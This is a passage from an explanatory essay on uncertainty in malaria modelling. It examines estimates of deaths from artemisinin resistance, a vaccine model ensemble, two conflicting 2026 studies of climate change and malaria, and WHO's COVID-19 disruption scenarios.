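It also cannot show what happens when two parameters are wrong at once. Lubell and colleagues cite a failure rate of 58% for artesunate-mefloquine on the Thai border. Using 58% instead of 30% in the formula above raises deaths from treatment failure from 88,000 to about 187,000. Raising only the chance of severe illness, from 2% to 5%, gives 220,000. Changing both gives about 466,000, which neither bar would reach. Lubell and colleagues partly addressed this by varying treatment coverage and effectiveness together. If only 40% of patients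 got artemisinin-based treatment, the extra deaths in sub-Saharan Africa ranged from roughly 35,000 to 130,000, depending on the failure rate. With full coverage and drugs that worked in only 30% of patients, they rose to around 300,000.

A probabilistic analysis includes such combinations, weighted by how likely they are. Lubell and colleagues drew 1,000 values from each distribution for each country. For the chance of severe illness, they used a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters were 3 and 156, the numbers of patients in the trial who did and did not become severely ill. The central 95% of this distribution runs from 0.4% to 4.5%. Projected deaths are almost proportional to the chance of severe illness, so uncertainty in that chance alone would give a range of roughly 24,000 to 276,000 deaths around the estimate of 116,000.

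Hospital death rates add little uncertainty. The 8.5% death rate for African patients on artesunate is based on 2,712 patients and has a 95% interval of about 7.4% to 9.5%. If 60% of severe patients reach hospital, the count of only three patients in the Das trial accounts for close to 90% of the variance in log deaths from treatment failure, and the death rate outside hospital accounts for most of the rest. A bigger trial of hospital treatment would barely narrow the range of estimated deaths.

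The probabilistic analysis sampled values for the chance of severe illness and for the death rates, but held the 30% failure rate, the number of malaria cases and access to hospital fixed. The resulting interval therefore applies to one scenario, and someone who took it for the full uncertainty about deaths from resistance would be far too confident.

The choice of distribution can also understate uncertainty. In their one-at-a-time analysis, Lubell and colleagues let the death rate for severe malaria without hospital care range from 40% to 90%. In the probabilistic analysis for high-transmission areas, they gave it a beta distribution centred on 50%, and about 27% of draws fall below 40%. Their Delphi paper had recommended describing the experts' disagreement with suitable distributions, but the middle half of this one covers only about 22 percentage points, while the middle half of the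 Delphi answers covered 35 points for young children and 41 for adults.

Correlation between parameters causes problems in both kinds of analysis. Two parameters are correlated if learning that one is high changes what we should expect the other to be. The answers to the two Delphi questions are probably correlated, because a doctor who defines "severe" broadly should give a high chance of becoming severe and a low chance that a severe case dies, and a doctor who defines it narrowly should do the opposite. An analysis that draws the two numbers independently will sometimes combine a high chance of severe illness with a high death rate among severe cases, although no single definition would justify both.

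For a product of two probabilities, if σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their logarithms and ρ is the correlation between them, the variance of the logarithm of the product is

σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂.

For young children in high-transmission areas, the spread of the panel's answers corresponds to a standard deviation, on the natural-log scale, of about 1.08 for the chance of severe illness and 0.43 for the chance of death. If the two are independent, the middle half of the results is within a factor of 2.2 of the median. With a correlation of −0.5 the factor is 1.9, and with +0.5 it is 2.5. The correlation has only a modest effect because the chance of severe illness is much more uncertain than the chance of death. If both were equally uncertain, a perfect negative correlation would cancel the uncertainty entirely.

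The same problem arises with mosquitoes. A large population of short-lived mosquitoes may fit infection surveys as well as a small population of long-lived ones. Drawing survival and density independently would also produce large populations of long-lived mosquitoes, which the surveys rule out. Griffin and colleagues avoided this by repeating the calibration for every set of parameters they drew.

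Uncertainty in the total also depends on whether errors are correlated between countries. If a modeller draws the chance of severe illness separately for each country, high values in some cancel low values in others, and the total looks more certain than it is. But an estimate of one poorly measured biological quantity is probably too high or too low everywhere at once. Lubell and colleagues put treatment costs under resistance at $146 million, with an interval of $134 million to $167 million. The interval is lopsided like the distribution for severe illness, which suggests that their draws did not cancel in this way, since independent draws would have smoothed out the asymmetry.

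### Later estimates for Africa

In 2014, Lubell and colleagues saw no evidence that artemisinin resistance had spread to Africa. WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025) now lists at least eight African countries with confirmed or suspected partial resistance. Partial resistance means that the drug clears parasites more slowly but usually still works alongside its partner drug. *Understanding the global rise of artemisinin resistance* reports that the share of parasite samples in Uganda carrying a recognised or candidate resistance mutation rose from about 1% in 2013 to 26% in 2022. Pindolia, Martinez-Vega and colleagues (2026) write in *Africa cannot afford to wait for malaria treatment failure* that this "isn't treatment failure yet", but they also report signs that the most widely used combination is losing efficacy in Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Uganda and Tanzania.

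Slow clearance alone would do much less damage than the 30% failure rate. Slater and colleagues simulated five years of malaria in Africa and found 10 million extra cases if parasites resisted only artemisinin, 39 million if they resisted only the partner drug, and 78 million if resistance to both reached the levels then seen in one Cambodian province. They describe the 78 million as a 7% increase, but it is 5.5% of their own total of 1,420 million cases without resistance. They did not estimate deaths, and they left severe malaria out of the model because it was unclear how well treatment prevents it or how resistance would change that. Lubell and colleagues filled essentially this gap using evidence from three patients.

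allAfrica's *Africa Sounds Alarm On Malaria Drug Resistance* cites a later estimate by Imperial College London researchers that includes deaths. The estimate is 16 million extra cases, 360,000 extra severe cases and 80,000 extra deaths a year if resistance to both drugs became widespread. The case count is close to a fifth of Slater's 78 million. The other two figures imply that 2.25% of extra cases become severe and that 22% of severe cases are fatal. Both rates are close to those in the 116,000 estimate, although that estimate applied its 2% to failed treatments, not to extra cases.

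The two death counts agree reasonably well, but they may not be independent evidence. WHO estimated 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. At that death rate, the 16 million extra cases would cause about 35,000 deaths. The higher figure could still be reasonable, because failing drugs would also endanger people who would have caught malaria anyway.

Newer modelling has focused on how fast resistance will spread. Watson, Muchiri and colleagues (2024), in *Risk of selection and timelines for the continued spread of artemisinin*, mapped resistance mutations from 3,808 surveys and used a transmission model to estimate how quickly they would become more common. The estimated time for them to rise from 1% to 10% of parasites ranged from 6 to 41 years, depending on the region. The model's rates for Uganda agreed with field data within the margin of error, but were generally slower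 than the observed rates. If treatment and transmission stay as they are, Watson and colleagues expect an average of 31% of treatments in Africa to fail by 2060, with 53 million failures that year. By that projection, the failure rate Lubell and colleagues assumed would arrive in about 35 years.

Watson and colleagues give a "parameter uncertainty range" of 26 to 94 million failures, which they produced by setting the starting level of resistance and the factors that drive its spread first to the upper limits of their 95% intervals, then to the lower limits. Moving all these inputs to their limits together gives a range wider than 95% for those inputs, for the same reason that multiplying quartiles gives one wider than 50%. But the range doesn't account for changes in drug policy, malaria control or the assumed pattern of geographical spread. Most of its width must also come from the number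 of treated cases rather than from resistance. The failure rate varies only from 25% to 35%, while the figures imply that the number of treated cases varies from about 106 to 271 million.

The projections do not convert treatment failures into deaths, but the rates in the 2014 estimate can be used to do so. If 5% of treatments failed, the central projection would contain about 44 million fewer failures. The 2014 estimate assumes that 2% of failures become severe and 20% of severe cases die, so 44 million failures would mean about 180,000 deaths. If between 0.5% and 5% of failures become severe, deaths range from about 45,000 to 450,000. Ten years of better data on resistance genes have not reduced the uncertainty in this step.

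In *Africa Needs Urgent Action to Protect ‘Miracle’ Malaria Drugs*, the journalist Fiona Walker (2026) quotes two modellers on the scale of the danger. Oliver Watson says the drugs could fail to clear infections in up to half a billion more patients. Maciej Boni, an epidemiologist at Temple University, says deaths in the worst-affected countries could rise by 20% over five years. Africa had about 580,000 malaria deaths in 2024, and 20% of that happens to be 116,000. This match is weak confirmation, because Boni was speaking in an interview about high-burden countries and the article does not explain where the 20% comes from.

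Evidence from 2026 bears on one part of the older estimate, the 27,000 deaths from hospitals returning to quinine. *How Should We Treat Severe Malaria* (Rosenthal, Kamya and colleagues, 2026) reviews two Ugandan studies of children in hospital with malaria who received artesunate. In the larger study, of 465 children, about half had parasites with resistance mutations. Those parasites took longer to clear, but 2.8% of the children carrying them died within 28 days, compared with 6.6% of the children with sensitive parasites, a difference that could be due to chance. The smaller study, of 100 children, recorded no deaths.

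Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that artesunate should remain the standard treatment. If hospitals follow that advice and the drug keeps working, most of the scenario's 27,000 deaths would not occur. Some doctors are nonetheless considering a return to quinine. The two studies covered only two of the roughly twenty known resistance mutations.

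## Uncertainty about the model itself

Lubell and colleagues ran 1,000 random draws of parameter values through the same decision tree, which leaves out the new infections that failed treatments cause. No interval calculated with that tree can show how many deaths are missed because of this omission. This is an example of structural uncertainty, which is doubt about which mechanisms and equations a model should contain.

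The arithmetic that turns scenarios into a forecast also works for models. If M stands for a model and Y for the number of deaths,

P(Y) = Σ_M P(M) × P(Y | M).

An interval from one model shows the range of likely outcomes if that model is correct. Reading it as the full range of uncertainty assumes the model is certain to be correct. A good fit to past data does not justify that assumption, because several sets of equations can fit the same data and still give different projections for conditions the data do not cover, such as a new vaccine or a hotter climate.

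### Fourteen versions of one malaria model

Weather forecasters have long dealt with uncertainty about the model itself by running an ensemble, a set of different models applied to the same question. Smith, Ross and colleagues (2012) did this for the RTS,S malaria vaccine in *Ensemble Modeling of the Likely Public Health Impact*. They started with a simulation in which natural immunity never fades and everyone of the same age has the same risk of infectious bites and the same chance of treatment. They then built 30 versions with different assumptions. In some, immunity faded over time, and in others the risk of infection or access to treatment varied from person to person.

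They then fitted each version to the same 61 datasets, which covered ten kinds of measurement. They dropped 16 versions that fitted badly or nearly duplicated others. The remaining 14 all reproduced the age patterns of infection and illness adequately. The table shows five of them in a setting where each person receives 20 infectious bites a year. The last column gives the share of illnesses that vaccinating 80% of the whole population every five years would prevent over ten years.

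| Version | Misfit to data (lower is better) | Infectious bites needed for immunity to infection | Illnesses per person per year | Deaths per 100,000 per year | Illnesses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.82 | 1,514 | 1.24 | 313 | 18% |
| Immunity halves every 1,000 years | 0.81 | 2,921 | 1.36 | 474 | 15% |
| Susceptibility to other illnesses varies | 0.84 | 103,656 | 1.54 | 318 | 17% |
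| Risk of infection varies between people and over time | 1.14 | 1,011 | 1.14 | 315 | 6% |
| Access to treatment and susceptibility to other illnesses vary | 1.02 | 3,529 | 2.14 | 314 | 20% |

The third column shows roughly how many infectious bites a person must accumulate before natural immunity starts to block new infections. Across the 14 versions, the fitted value ranged from 633 to 103,656. At 20 bites a year, a person would reach the lowest value in 32 years and the highest in about 5,000, so in some versions this kind of immunity hardly exists. The data could not show which value was right, but the version with the highest value gave almost the same death rate and vaccine effect as the original model.

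The version in which immunity halves every 1,000 years fitted the data as well as the original but produced 51% more deaths. Immunity with so long a half-life barely fades, so the two versions have nearly the same structure. Most of the difference in deaths probably arises because fitting the new version gave the remaining parameters different values, including a much lower threshold for how many parasites in the blood make an illness severe. Uncertainty about structure is therefore hard to separate from uncertainty about parameters, because changing an equation changes which parameter values fit best.

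Smith and colleagues ran each version five times to measure chance variation. The original model's death rate had a standard deviation between runs of 32 per 100,000, so someone who had only that model might report a range of about 249 to 377. Six of the other 13 versions fall outside that range. Averaged over the ensemble, chance produces a standard deviation of about 39, compared with about 72 from the differences between versions. For illnesses, chance moved the original model's result by less than 1%, while the versions differed twofold.

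The effect of mass vaccination on illness ranged from 6% to 20%. Smith and colleagues did not weight the model versions by fit. Weighting would have mattered here, because both ends of the range come from versions with a misfit above 1, and the eight that fitted best give 12% to 18%. It would matter much less for the death rate, because the version with the best fit gives the highest death rate in the ensemble.

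The versions agreed much better where transmission was low, at two infectious bites a year. Mass vaccination there prevented about 80% of illnesses by the fourteenth year. Smith and colleagues had expected more disagreement, since they had calibrated their earlier model mainly with data from places with a lot of malaria. They concluded that people who are seldom bitten acquire little immunity, so it matters less how a model represents it. For severe illness and deaths, however, the versions differed more where transmission was low. The ensemble was still usable for deciding whom to vaccinate. Vaccinating infants saved the most lives per dose at 20 bites a year, while vaccinating everyone saved the most at two.

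However, all 14 versions descend from the same original model, and all assume that mosquitoes mix evenly across the area and that the health system stays essentially unchanged. If one of these assumptions is wrong, all 14 versions share the error, and the spread of their results does not show it. The comparison by Cameron and colleagues is a stronger test because its models came from separate groups, but it included only three.

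### Two climate studies in the same journal

Structural differences of this size are easy to see when one team introduces them on purpose, but harder to see across studies published by separate teams. In 2026 *Nature* published two studies of climate change and malaria in Africa that seem at first to contradict each other.

*Projected impacts of climate change on malaria in Africa* (Symons, Moran and colleagues, 2026) combines 25 years of data on climate, malaria, control measures, living conditions and extreme weather. It projects 123 million additional cases (range 49.5 to 203 million) and 532,000 additional deaths (range 195,000 to 912,000) between 2024 and 2050, compared with a world in which temperatures stop rising. The projection assumes a middle path for greenhouse gas emissions and malaria control at its current level.

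In *The past and future impact of climate change on childhood malaria*, Carlson, Carleton and colleagues (2026) projected that malaria would fall slightly across the continent. According to the Climate Impact Lab, climate change would mean about 5 fewer children per 1,000 carrying the parasite by 2100 on the middle path, and 20 fewer on the high path, with a 95% interval from 0 to 52.

| | Symons and colleagues | Carlson and colleagues |
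|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cases and deaths | Share of children aged 2–10 infected |
| Period | 2024–2050 | 2015–2100 |
| Emissions | Middle path | Low, middle and high paths |
| Effects of extreme weather | Floods and cyclones damage homes and nets and cut off care | Unusually wet or dry months, felt for up to three months afterwards |
| Held fixed | Malaria control and the death rate | Everything except climate |

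Carlson and colleagues averaged 50,425 infection surveys from 1900 to 2016 by province and month. Their regression relates the share of children infected to the month's temperature, the square of that temperature, and whether that month or any of the previous three was unusually wet or dry. It also includes a fixed level for each province, a seasonal pattern for each region, a smooth trend for each country, and adjustments for two periods of intensive malaria control. The estimated effect of temperature therefore comes mostly from differences between warmer and cooler months in the same province, so the method assumes that malaria responds to decades of warming in much the same way as to a warm month.

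Infection peaked at 24.9°C and was about 8 percentage points lower at temperatures 10 degrees above or below that. For a temperature T, the loss compared with the peak is roughly

0.08 × (T − 24.9)² percentage points.

Two degrees of warming would raise infection by about 1.2 points in a place at 20°C and lower it by 1.3 points in a place at 28°C. This is why the projections show increases in the Ethiopian highlands and southern Africa and decreases in West Africa. Where the average temperature is near 25°C, as in much of central Africa, the direction of change is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the temperature at which infection peaks runs from 21.0 to 27.1°C.

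Carlson and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their result by combining 1,000 random draws of the regression's coefficients with 10 climate models, which gave 10,000 projections for each emissions path. All of these projections use the same regression, which has no term for a cyclone closing a clinic for a year, so none of them includes such an event.

### Damage from floods and recovery from it

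Symons and colleagues attribute 79% of their additional cases and 93% of their additional deaths to extreme weather. Floods and cyclones destroy houses and bed nets, and they cut roads, which keeps people from getting tests and drugs. If the model left out these effects, it would project only about 37,000 of the 532,000 additional deaths, far below the bottom of the published range.

At 2024 levels, Africa would have about 7 billion malaria cases and 15 million deaths over the same period, so climate change would add roughly 1.8% to cases and 3.5% to deaths. According to Tandon (2026), in *Climate change could lead to 500,000 'additional' malaria deaths in Africa*, the death count assumes that malaria's death rate stays the same. But applying the 2024 average of about 0.22% to the 123 million extra cases gives about 266,000 deaths, half the projected number, so the projection can't come from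 that calculation alone. The most likely explanation is that floods also cut off treatment for people who would have caught malaria anyway. If so, the total depends on how much deadlier malaria is without treatment, and earlier modellers had to rely on estimates of that from specialists who disagreed widely.

It depends just as much on how fast protection comes back after a disaster. Suppose a flood takes away a share L of a district's protection, and the protection then returns gradually, taking τ years on average. The total loss is

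L × τ.

If a flood removes 40% of a district's protection, and that protection returns in three months on average, the district loses the equivalent of 0.1 years of full protection. If recovery takes two years, the loss is 0.8 years, eight times as much. Extra deaths from disruption should be roughly proportional to this loss, unless floods come too often for a district to recover between them. Halving the recovery time throughout the model would then cut the 532,000 deaths to about 285,000.

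The abstract by Symons and colleagues and their partners' public summaries of the project omit the rates of damage and recovery, so readers of those accounts cannot tell whether the rates came from field measurements, assumptions or specialists' judgement. The weather inputs are clearer. Boston Consulting Group, which worked on the project, mentions insurance-industry data on flood risk, and the climate models show fewer moderate cyclones in the Indian Ocean but more of the most severe category.

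One public assumption about recovery is pessimistic. The Malaria Atlas Project's *Climate Impacts on Malaria in Africa* describes the study as modelling "unmitigated disruptions" to malaria control. Without mitigation, such disruptions could last for months or even years, according to the Malaria Atlas Project's *Climate change could cause more than 500,000 malaria deaths*. In practice, governments and aid agencies often send nets and drugs after a flood. A ministry planning for disasters can use the projection to see what such help could prevent, but the projection is probably too high as a forecast.

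Field evidence supports the direction of the effect. *Long-lasting household damage from Cyclone Idai increases malaria risk* presents evidence from western Mozambique, and Duke University's *Extreme Weather and Malaria Control (minimizing the impact of disruptions)* reports data from Madagascar in which interruptions after cyclones eroded earlier progress against malaria. The size of the effect is less certain. Mozambique recorded nearly 15,000 malaria cases after Idai in 2019, but some of those people would have fallen ill without the cyclone. Estimating a continental total over 26 years from a few disasters requires a great deal of extrapolation.

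In an earlier version of the work, Boston Consulting Group projected 554,000 additional deaths for 2030 to 2049, close to the later total of 532,000. But the earlier total covers 20 years and the later one about 26, so the yearly average fell from about 28,000 to 20,000.

### Where the studies conflict

The two teams agree that the effect of temperature and ordinary rainfall on mosquitoes and parasites will change malaria little overall by mid-century. In Madge (2026), *Climate change and extreme weather events threats to African malaria control*, the climate scientist Matt Palmer, who worked with Symons, says that these ecological changes alone will have a minimal overall effect by 2050. Tandon puts that effect at a 0.12% rise in cases. This is hard to reconcile exactly with the 21% of additional cases that the study does not attribute to extreme weather, which would be about 0.4% of all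 cases over the period. The two figures may measure different things, but both are small. Carlson and colleagues project a fall of 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points in infection by mid-century, depending on emissions, with intervals that include zero. Since about 24% of children were infected in 2010–2015, the change is around 1% of the existing level or less. Both teams also find increases in the highlands and the south, and decreases in hotter regions such as the Sahel.

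The studies disagree about floods. Carlson and colleagues found that infection rises two to three months after a very wet month, but that more frequent flooding would have a "trivial" effect compared with that of temperature. However, they define floods much more broadly, counting any month with rainfall in the top tenth for that province and time of year, and most such months do not destroy hospitals. Their regression also covers only the first three months after the rain, so it would miss most of the harm from a slow recovery. It measures the combined effect of new breeding sites and lost bed nets and cannot separate the two.

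The age of the surveys also matters, because nearly two-thirds date from before 2000, when far fewer Africans slept under treated nets and floods had less protection to destroy. The Malaria Atlas Project estimates that more frequent extreme weather could reduce the future benefit of high coverage by 17%. Carlson and colleagues report that their main findings are stable over time, but they checked this using the same three-month window. They also warn that poor rainfall records may have led them to underestimate the effect of rain. A better test would use only recent surveys from places with good net coverage and follow those places for two years after major floods.

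Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the difference between measuring infections and measuring deaths. If a cyclone closed every clinic in a district for a month, deaths could rise sharply while the share of infected children hardly changed, because many of them were already carrying the parasite. A study of infection would show almost no effect. Carlson and colleagues did not convert their results into cases or deaths, since that would require a transmission model and many more assumptions about the population. Their continental average also counts every province equally, whether it has 50,000 inhabitants or 10 million, so multiplying it by Africa's population would give a misleading number of affected children.

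The study by Carlson and colleagues is therefore the better starting point for whether Africa will become too hot for malaria, and the study by Symons and colleagues is better for what a worse flood season could do to a malaria programme. Subtracting one result from the other would be a mistake. Averaging them would be too, because both describe the ecological effect but only one describes the damage to health care.

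Neither study forecasts how much malaria there will be in 2050. Infection in African children fell from about 40% in the early twentieth century to 24% by 2010–2015, a fall more than 200 times as large as the increase that Carlson and colleagues attribute to climate change over the same period. Control programmes, health care and economic growth caused most of the fall, and both studies hold these factors constant in their projections. In Tandon (2026), *Climate change is driving a ‘shift’ in childhood malaria risk across Africa*, the Oxford geographer Janey Messina warns against reading the childhood study as a forecast of the total burden, because it leaves out inequality, migration, conflict and access to treatment.

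### Critics of the climate projections

Some malaria researchers doubt that the evidence supports any confident projection. In the 2024 preprint *Climate Change and Malaria*, Laydon, Smith and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and concluded that the influence of climate change on future transmission is "far less certain than previously stated". They consider an effect highly plausible, but used a simple statistical model to show that environmental variables alone do not explain how malaria has varied across places and years. Two of them, David L. Smith and Samir Bhatt, also co-wrote the paper by Symons and colleagues.

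Their criticism of rainfall projections is the most relevant here. Heavy rain can create breeding sites or wash them out, depending on local drainage, ecology and mosquito species. Laydon and colleagues expect climate change to bring more floods and droughts, and expect both to reduce transmission. Carlson and colleagues found that transmission rises two to three months after very wet months, so the two groups disagree even on the direction of the effect. The argument has less bearing on the deaths projected by Symons and colleagues, because floods that wash away larvae can still destroy clinics.

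Laydon and colleagues also object that studies of temperature and malaria over time lack data on drug resistance, which spread through Africa in the 1990s while the continent was warming. The smooth trend for each country in Carlson and colleagues' regression should account for part of the effect of resistance, which usually builds up over years, but not for a sudden failure of treatment.

In the *Peer Review File* for the study by Carlson and colleagues, one referee of the first version also found the analysis superficial and the conclusions unconvincing, objecting that it applied established methods to old data. The estimated probability that past warming had raised malaria across Africa fell from 66% in the preprint, Carlson, Carleton and colleagues' *The historical fingerprint and future impact of climate change on childhood malaria*, to 59% in the final paper, and the interval around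 the estimate became about a quarter wider. The surveys were the same, but one of the changes was in the method for calculating statistical uncertainty. Even the interval from a single regression therefore depends on choices that reasonable statisticians make differently.

Symons and colleagues' headline figures did not change between the preprint and the journal version. Two outside reviewers of the preprint, *Projected ecological and disruptive impacts of climate change on malaria in Africa*, rated the strength of its evidence at three and four out of five, and wanted it to cover more of the connected effects of climate change. The study leaves out hunger, conflict, migration and economic harm, all of which Boston Consulting Group expects to make malaria worse. Nobody has worked out whether these omissions lower the estimate more than the assumption that damage goes unrepaired raises it.

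A change in mosquito species could undermine the projected decline. *Anopheles stephensi*, an Asian species that thrives in cities, has recently invaded parts of East Africa. Carlson and colleagues note that it may be able to transmit falciparum malaria at temperatures up to about 37°C, compared with about 30°C for *Anopheles gambiae*, a major African carrier. They estimated their regression's temperature curve from a century of data in which African species did nearly all the biting. If *stephensi* spread across the continent, heat might no longer suppress malaria in West Africa as projected, and random draws from the existing curve would not capture that possibility.

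## Comparing projections with what happened in 2020 and 2025

The climate projections run to 2050 or later, so nobody can check them yet. Modellers have also projected malaria deaths for 2020, when COVID-19 threatened health services in Africa, and for 2025, when the United States cut its foreign aid. WHO has since published estimates of deaths in both years. Comparing them directly with the projections can mislead, partly because the conditions the modellers assumed did not occur and partly because WHO's estimates for Africa also come mostly from models.

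### A wrong model or a wrong scenario

Suppose a model projects 500 malaria deaths in a district if no bed nets arrive one year. Half the nets arrive, and 300 people die. Nobody knows how many people would have died without nets, so the difference of 200 deaths does not show whether the model was accurate.

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split such a gap into two parts. (A counterfactual world is one that did not happen, so nobody can observe it.) Write x for the conditions that the modellers assumed and x* for the conditions that occurred. M is the model's number of deaths under given conditions and T is the true number. Then

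M(x) − T(x*) = [M(x) − T(x)] + [T(x) − T(x*)].

The first bracket is the model's error under the conditions it assumed, and the second is the effect of conditions turning out differently. If 450 people would have died without nets, the projection was 50 too high, and the nets that arrived account for the other 150 of the difference. If 600 would have died, the projection was 100 too low, even though it exceeded the actual number of deaths.

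The two parts of the gap between projected and actual deaths can also cancel. Suppose a model projects 300 deaths if every net is delivered, but only half the nets arrive and 300 people die. If full delivery would have cut deaths to 200, the projection was 100 too high, and the missing nets led to 100 more deaths, which offset that error. Howerton and Lessler suggest adding the sizes of the two errors, which gives 200 here even though projected and actual deaths match.

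Part of the remedy, as with the Cambodian model, is to rerun the model under the conditions that occurred or to interpolate between existing scenarios. Once the model includes half the nets, any remaining gap between projection and outcome is model error. But this is only the error for half the nets, and the ministry may have based its decision on the projections for none and for all of them. Two models that are equally accurate for half the nets can differ greatly in those two cases.

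Data from many places can help to estimate the model's errors when all or none of the nets are delivered. In this example, some districts would receive nearly all their nets and others hardly any. Analysts can rerun the model for each district with the nets it actually received, then fit a curve showing how the model's error changes with the share of nets delivered. Alternatively, they can fit a curve to the actual deaths, use it to estimate how many people would have died in each district with no nets or with all of them, and compare the original projections with those estimates.

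Rerunning a model after the event requires trusting the modellers to be honest, because they already know the outcome. Howerton and Lessler suggest preparing a simple approximation of the model in advance, so that anyone can look up what it would have projected under any conditions.

Howerton and Lessler tested these methods on simulated outbreaks in 50 places. The scenarios assumed that 30% or 50% of people were vaccinated, and actual coverage lay somewhere in between. Rerunning the models recovered the true distribution of their errors in 14 of 20 comparisons, and fitting a curve to the outcomes did so in 10 of 20. These are modest results for a test with perfect data and models of nearly the right structure. They prefer fitting a curve in most cases because it can use established methods for estimating cause and effect. They recommend doing both where possible.

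Comparing the outcome only with the scenarios closest to what happened is simpler, but it gave biased results in the simulations because even the closest scenario differed somewhat from reality. An evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combined projections from many modelling teams during the pandemic, used this simpler method. It found that the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until unanticipated new variants made their assumptions obsolete.

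### Nine scenarios for 2020

In April 2020, as COVID-19 began to spread in Africa, WHO published nine scenarios for malaria in 41 countries south of the Sahara. The Malaria Atlas Project did the modelling. *Indirect effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on malaria intervention coverage* (Weiss, Bertozzi-Villa and colleagues, 2021) describes it in more detail. The modellers used infection surveys and data on nets and treatment to estimate the share of people infected in each 5-by-5-kilometre square, then converted infections into cases and untreated cases into deaths.

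The scenarios varied the supply of nets and access to treatment. Most African countries give out the bulk of their nets in mass campaigns every few years and the rest through routine channels such as antenatal clinics. The table shows the counts from WHO's *The potential impact of health service disruptions on the burden of malaria* (2020). The baseline uses WHO's estimate of deaths in 2018.

| Mass net campaigns | Cut in routine net supply | Cut in access to treatment | Deaths | Rise from baseline |
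|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | None | None | 386,000 | – |
| Cancelled | 25% | None | 412,000 | 7% |
| Cancelled | 50% | None | 416,000 | 8% |
| Cancelled | 75% | None | 418,000 | 8% |
| As planned | None | 25% | 488,000 | 26% |
| As planned | None | 50% | 597,000 | 55% |
| As planned | None | 75% | 715,000 | 85% |
| Cancelled | 25% | 25% | 521,000 | 35% |
| Cancelled | 50% | 50% | 640,000 | 66% |
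| Cancelled | 75% | 75% | 769,000 | 99% |

WHO's report labels all nine scenarios "No ITN campaigns" (ITNs are insecticide-treated nets), but Weiss and colleagues write that campaigns went ahead in the three scenarios that cut only treatment. The death counts for South Sudan, which had planned its largest net campaign ever for 2020, show that Weiss and colleagues are right. Cancelling that campaign and cutting routine net supply by a quarter adds almost 1,200 deaths there, while cutting treatment by a quarter adds only 105. The 105 would be far larger if it included the effect of cancelling the campaign.

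Treatment matters so much in these results because the model applies a death rate only to untreated cases. In effect it assumes that effective treatment prevents every death, which is the upper end (θ = 1) of the range that Griffin and colleagues used. If treatment coverage falls from f₀ to f₁ and the number of cases grows by a factor of g, deaths change by a factor of

g × (1 − f₁) / (1 − f₀).

The published results for the three treatment scenarios fit this formula closely if f₀ is about 46%. When a quarter of treatment is lost, cases grow by only 4%, but the untreated share rises from 54% to about 65%, and deaths rise by 26%. Weiss and colleagues note that other assessments without this assumption about untreated cases reached a contradictory conclusion. The ranking of nets and treatment therefore depends partly on the model's structure.

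In December 2021 WHO estimated that malaria had killed 627,000 people worldwide in 2020, 69,000 more than in 2019. It attributed 47,000 of the additional deaths to disrupted services. Deaths in sub-Saharan Africa rose by 12%, according to UN News' *COVID contributed to 69,000 malaria deaths WHO finds, though ‘doomsday scenario’ averted*.

The scenario with the death count closest to WHO's 2020 estimate is the wrong match, because WHO changed its method of estimating deaths after the projections were made. WHO put deaths in its African Region at 602,000 in 2020, close to the 597,000 in the scenario where half of all treatment disappears. But the new method also gave much higher numbers for earlier years, including about 540,000 deaths in the region in 2019.

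Percentages avoid most of this problem. About two-thirds of the additional deaths worldwide came from disrupted services, so disruption would account for roughly 8 of the 12 percentage points in Africa if the same proportion held there. The scenarios with cancelled campaigns and normal treatment give similar rises of 7–8%, but the match is a coincidence because the campaigns mostly went ahead. According to UN News, 58% of countries completed their planned campaigns in 2020, and 72% of the nets due for distribution worldwide had reached people by the end of the year. Treatment did suffer. Of 65 countries that answered a WHO survey, 37 reported losing between 5% and 50% of their malaria diagnosis and treatment services.

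No scenario combined these conditions, but interpolation gives a rough idea of what the model would have projected. Mass campaigns deliver about 80% of nets, so cancelling them and cutting routine supply by a quarter removes about 85% of the year's nets and raises deaths by 7%. If the effect is proportional, a shortfall of 28% raises deaths by about 2%. If the 37 countries lost an average of 10% of their treatment services, the others lost none, and all 65 countries count equally, the average loss is 5.7%, and the formula above gives a rise in deaths of about 6%. Together the two effects raise deaths by 8%, the same as the estimate derived from WHO's figures.

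However, the 10% is only a guess within the survey's range. An average loss of 5% in those 37 countries would give a total rise of about 5%, and a loss of 50% would give a rise of about 32%. Any rise between these limits would have been compatible with the model, so the match is weak evidence for it. The actual disruption lay between the baseline and the scenario with a quarter less treatment, along with a moderate shortage of nets.

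WHO's estimate is not an independent check on the scenarios, because the Malaria Atlas Project framework that produced them also informs WHO's yearly estimates of cases in the African countries with moderate or high transmission. If the framework exaggerates the danger of losing nets or treatment, WHO's later estimates may contain some of the same exaggeration.

The comparison also covers only one year. Nets that people already owned kept protecting them in 2020, and Weiss and colleagues expected most of the harm from missed deliveries to appear later. They left out several other measures, including insecticide spraying in houses and preventive drugs for children in the rainy season.

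Pedro Alonso, then director of WHO's malaria programme, credited "urgent and strenuous efforts" with averting the worst case. This is plausible, and the April scenarios may have helped persuade governments to go ahead with their campaigns. But WHO had not said how likely the worst case was, so the fact that it did not happen does not discredit the model or show how many deaths those efforts prevented.

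WHO's report had advised readers to use the models mainly to compare scenarios with one another, and the intervals in the paper by Weiss and colleagues support this advice. In the worst case, the interval for total deaths is 586,000 to 1,039,000, while the interval for the increase over the baseline is much narrower, at 348,000 to 422,000. Subtracting the baseline largely removes errors in the general level of malaria because they affect both scenarios. It does not remove errors in the assumption about untreated cases, and the narrow interval probably leaves most of that error out.

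### How WHO estimates malaria deaths

Most people who die of malaria in Africa have no death certificate that records the cause, so WHO has to estimate the number of deaths. Its method varies by country.

*How WHO estimate malaria cases and mortality*, an online summary of the methods annex to WHO's 2022 malaria report, describes three ways of estimating cases. WHO can use reported counts directly for countries with good records. For a second group, it adjusts the cases that clinics report to account for those they miss. This group includes ten African countries: Botswana, Eritrea, Ethiopia, the Gambia, Madagascar, Mauritania, Namibia, Rwanda, Senegal and Zimbabwe. For most of the rest of the continent, including Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, WHO infers cases from maps of infection prevalence. The ten countries account for a small share of African deaths. Ethiopia, by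 far the most populous of them, had about 4,800 deaths in the 2018 baseline for the COVID-19 scenarios, compared with about 96,000 in Nigeria.

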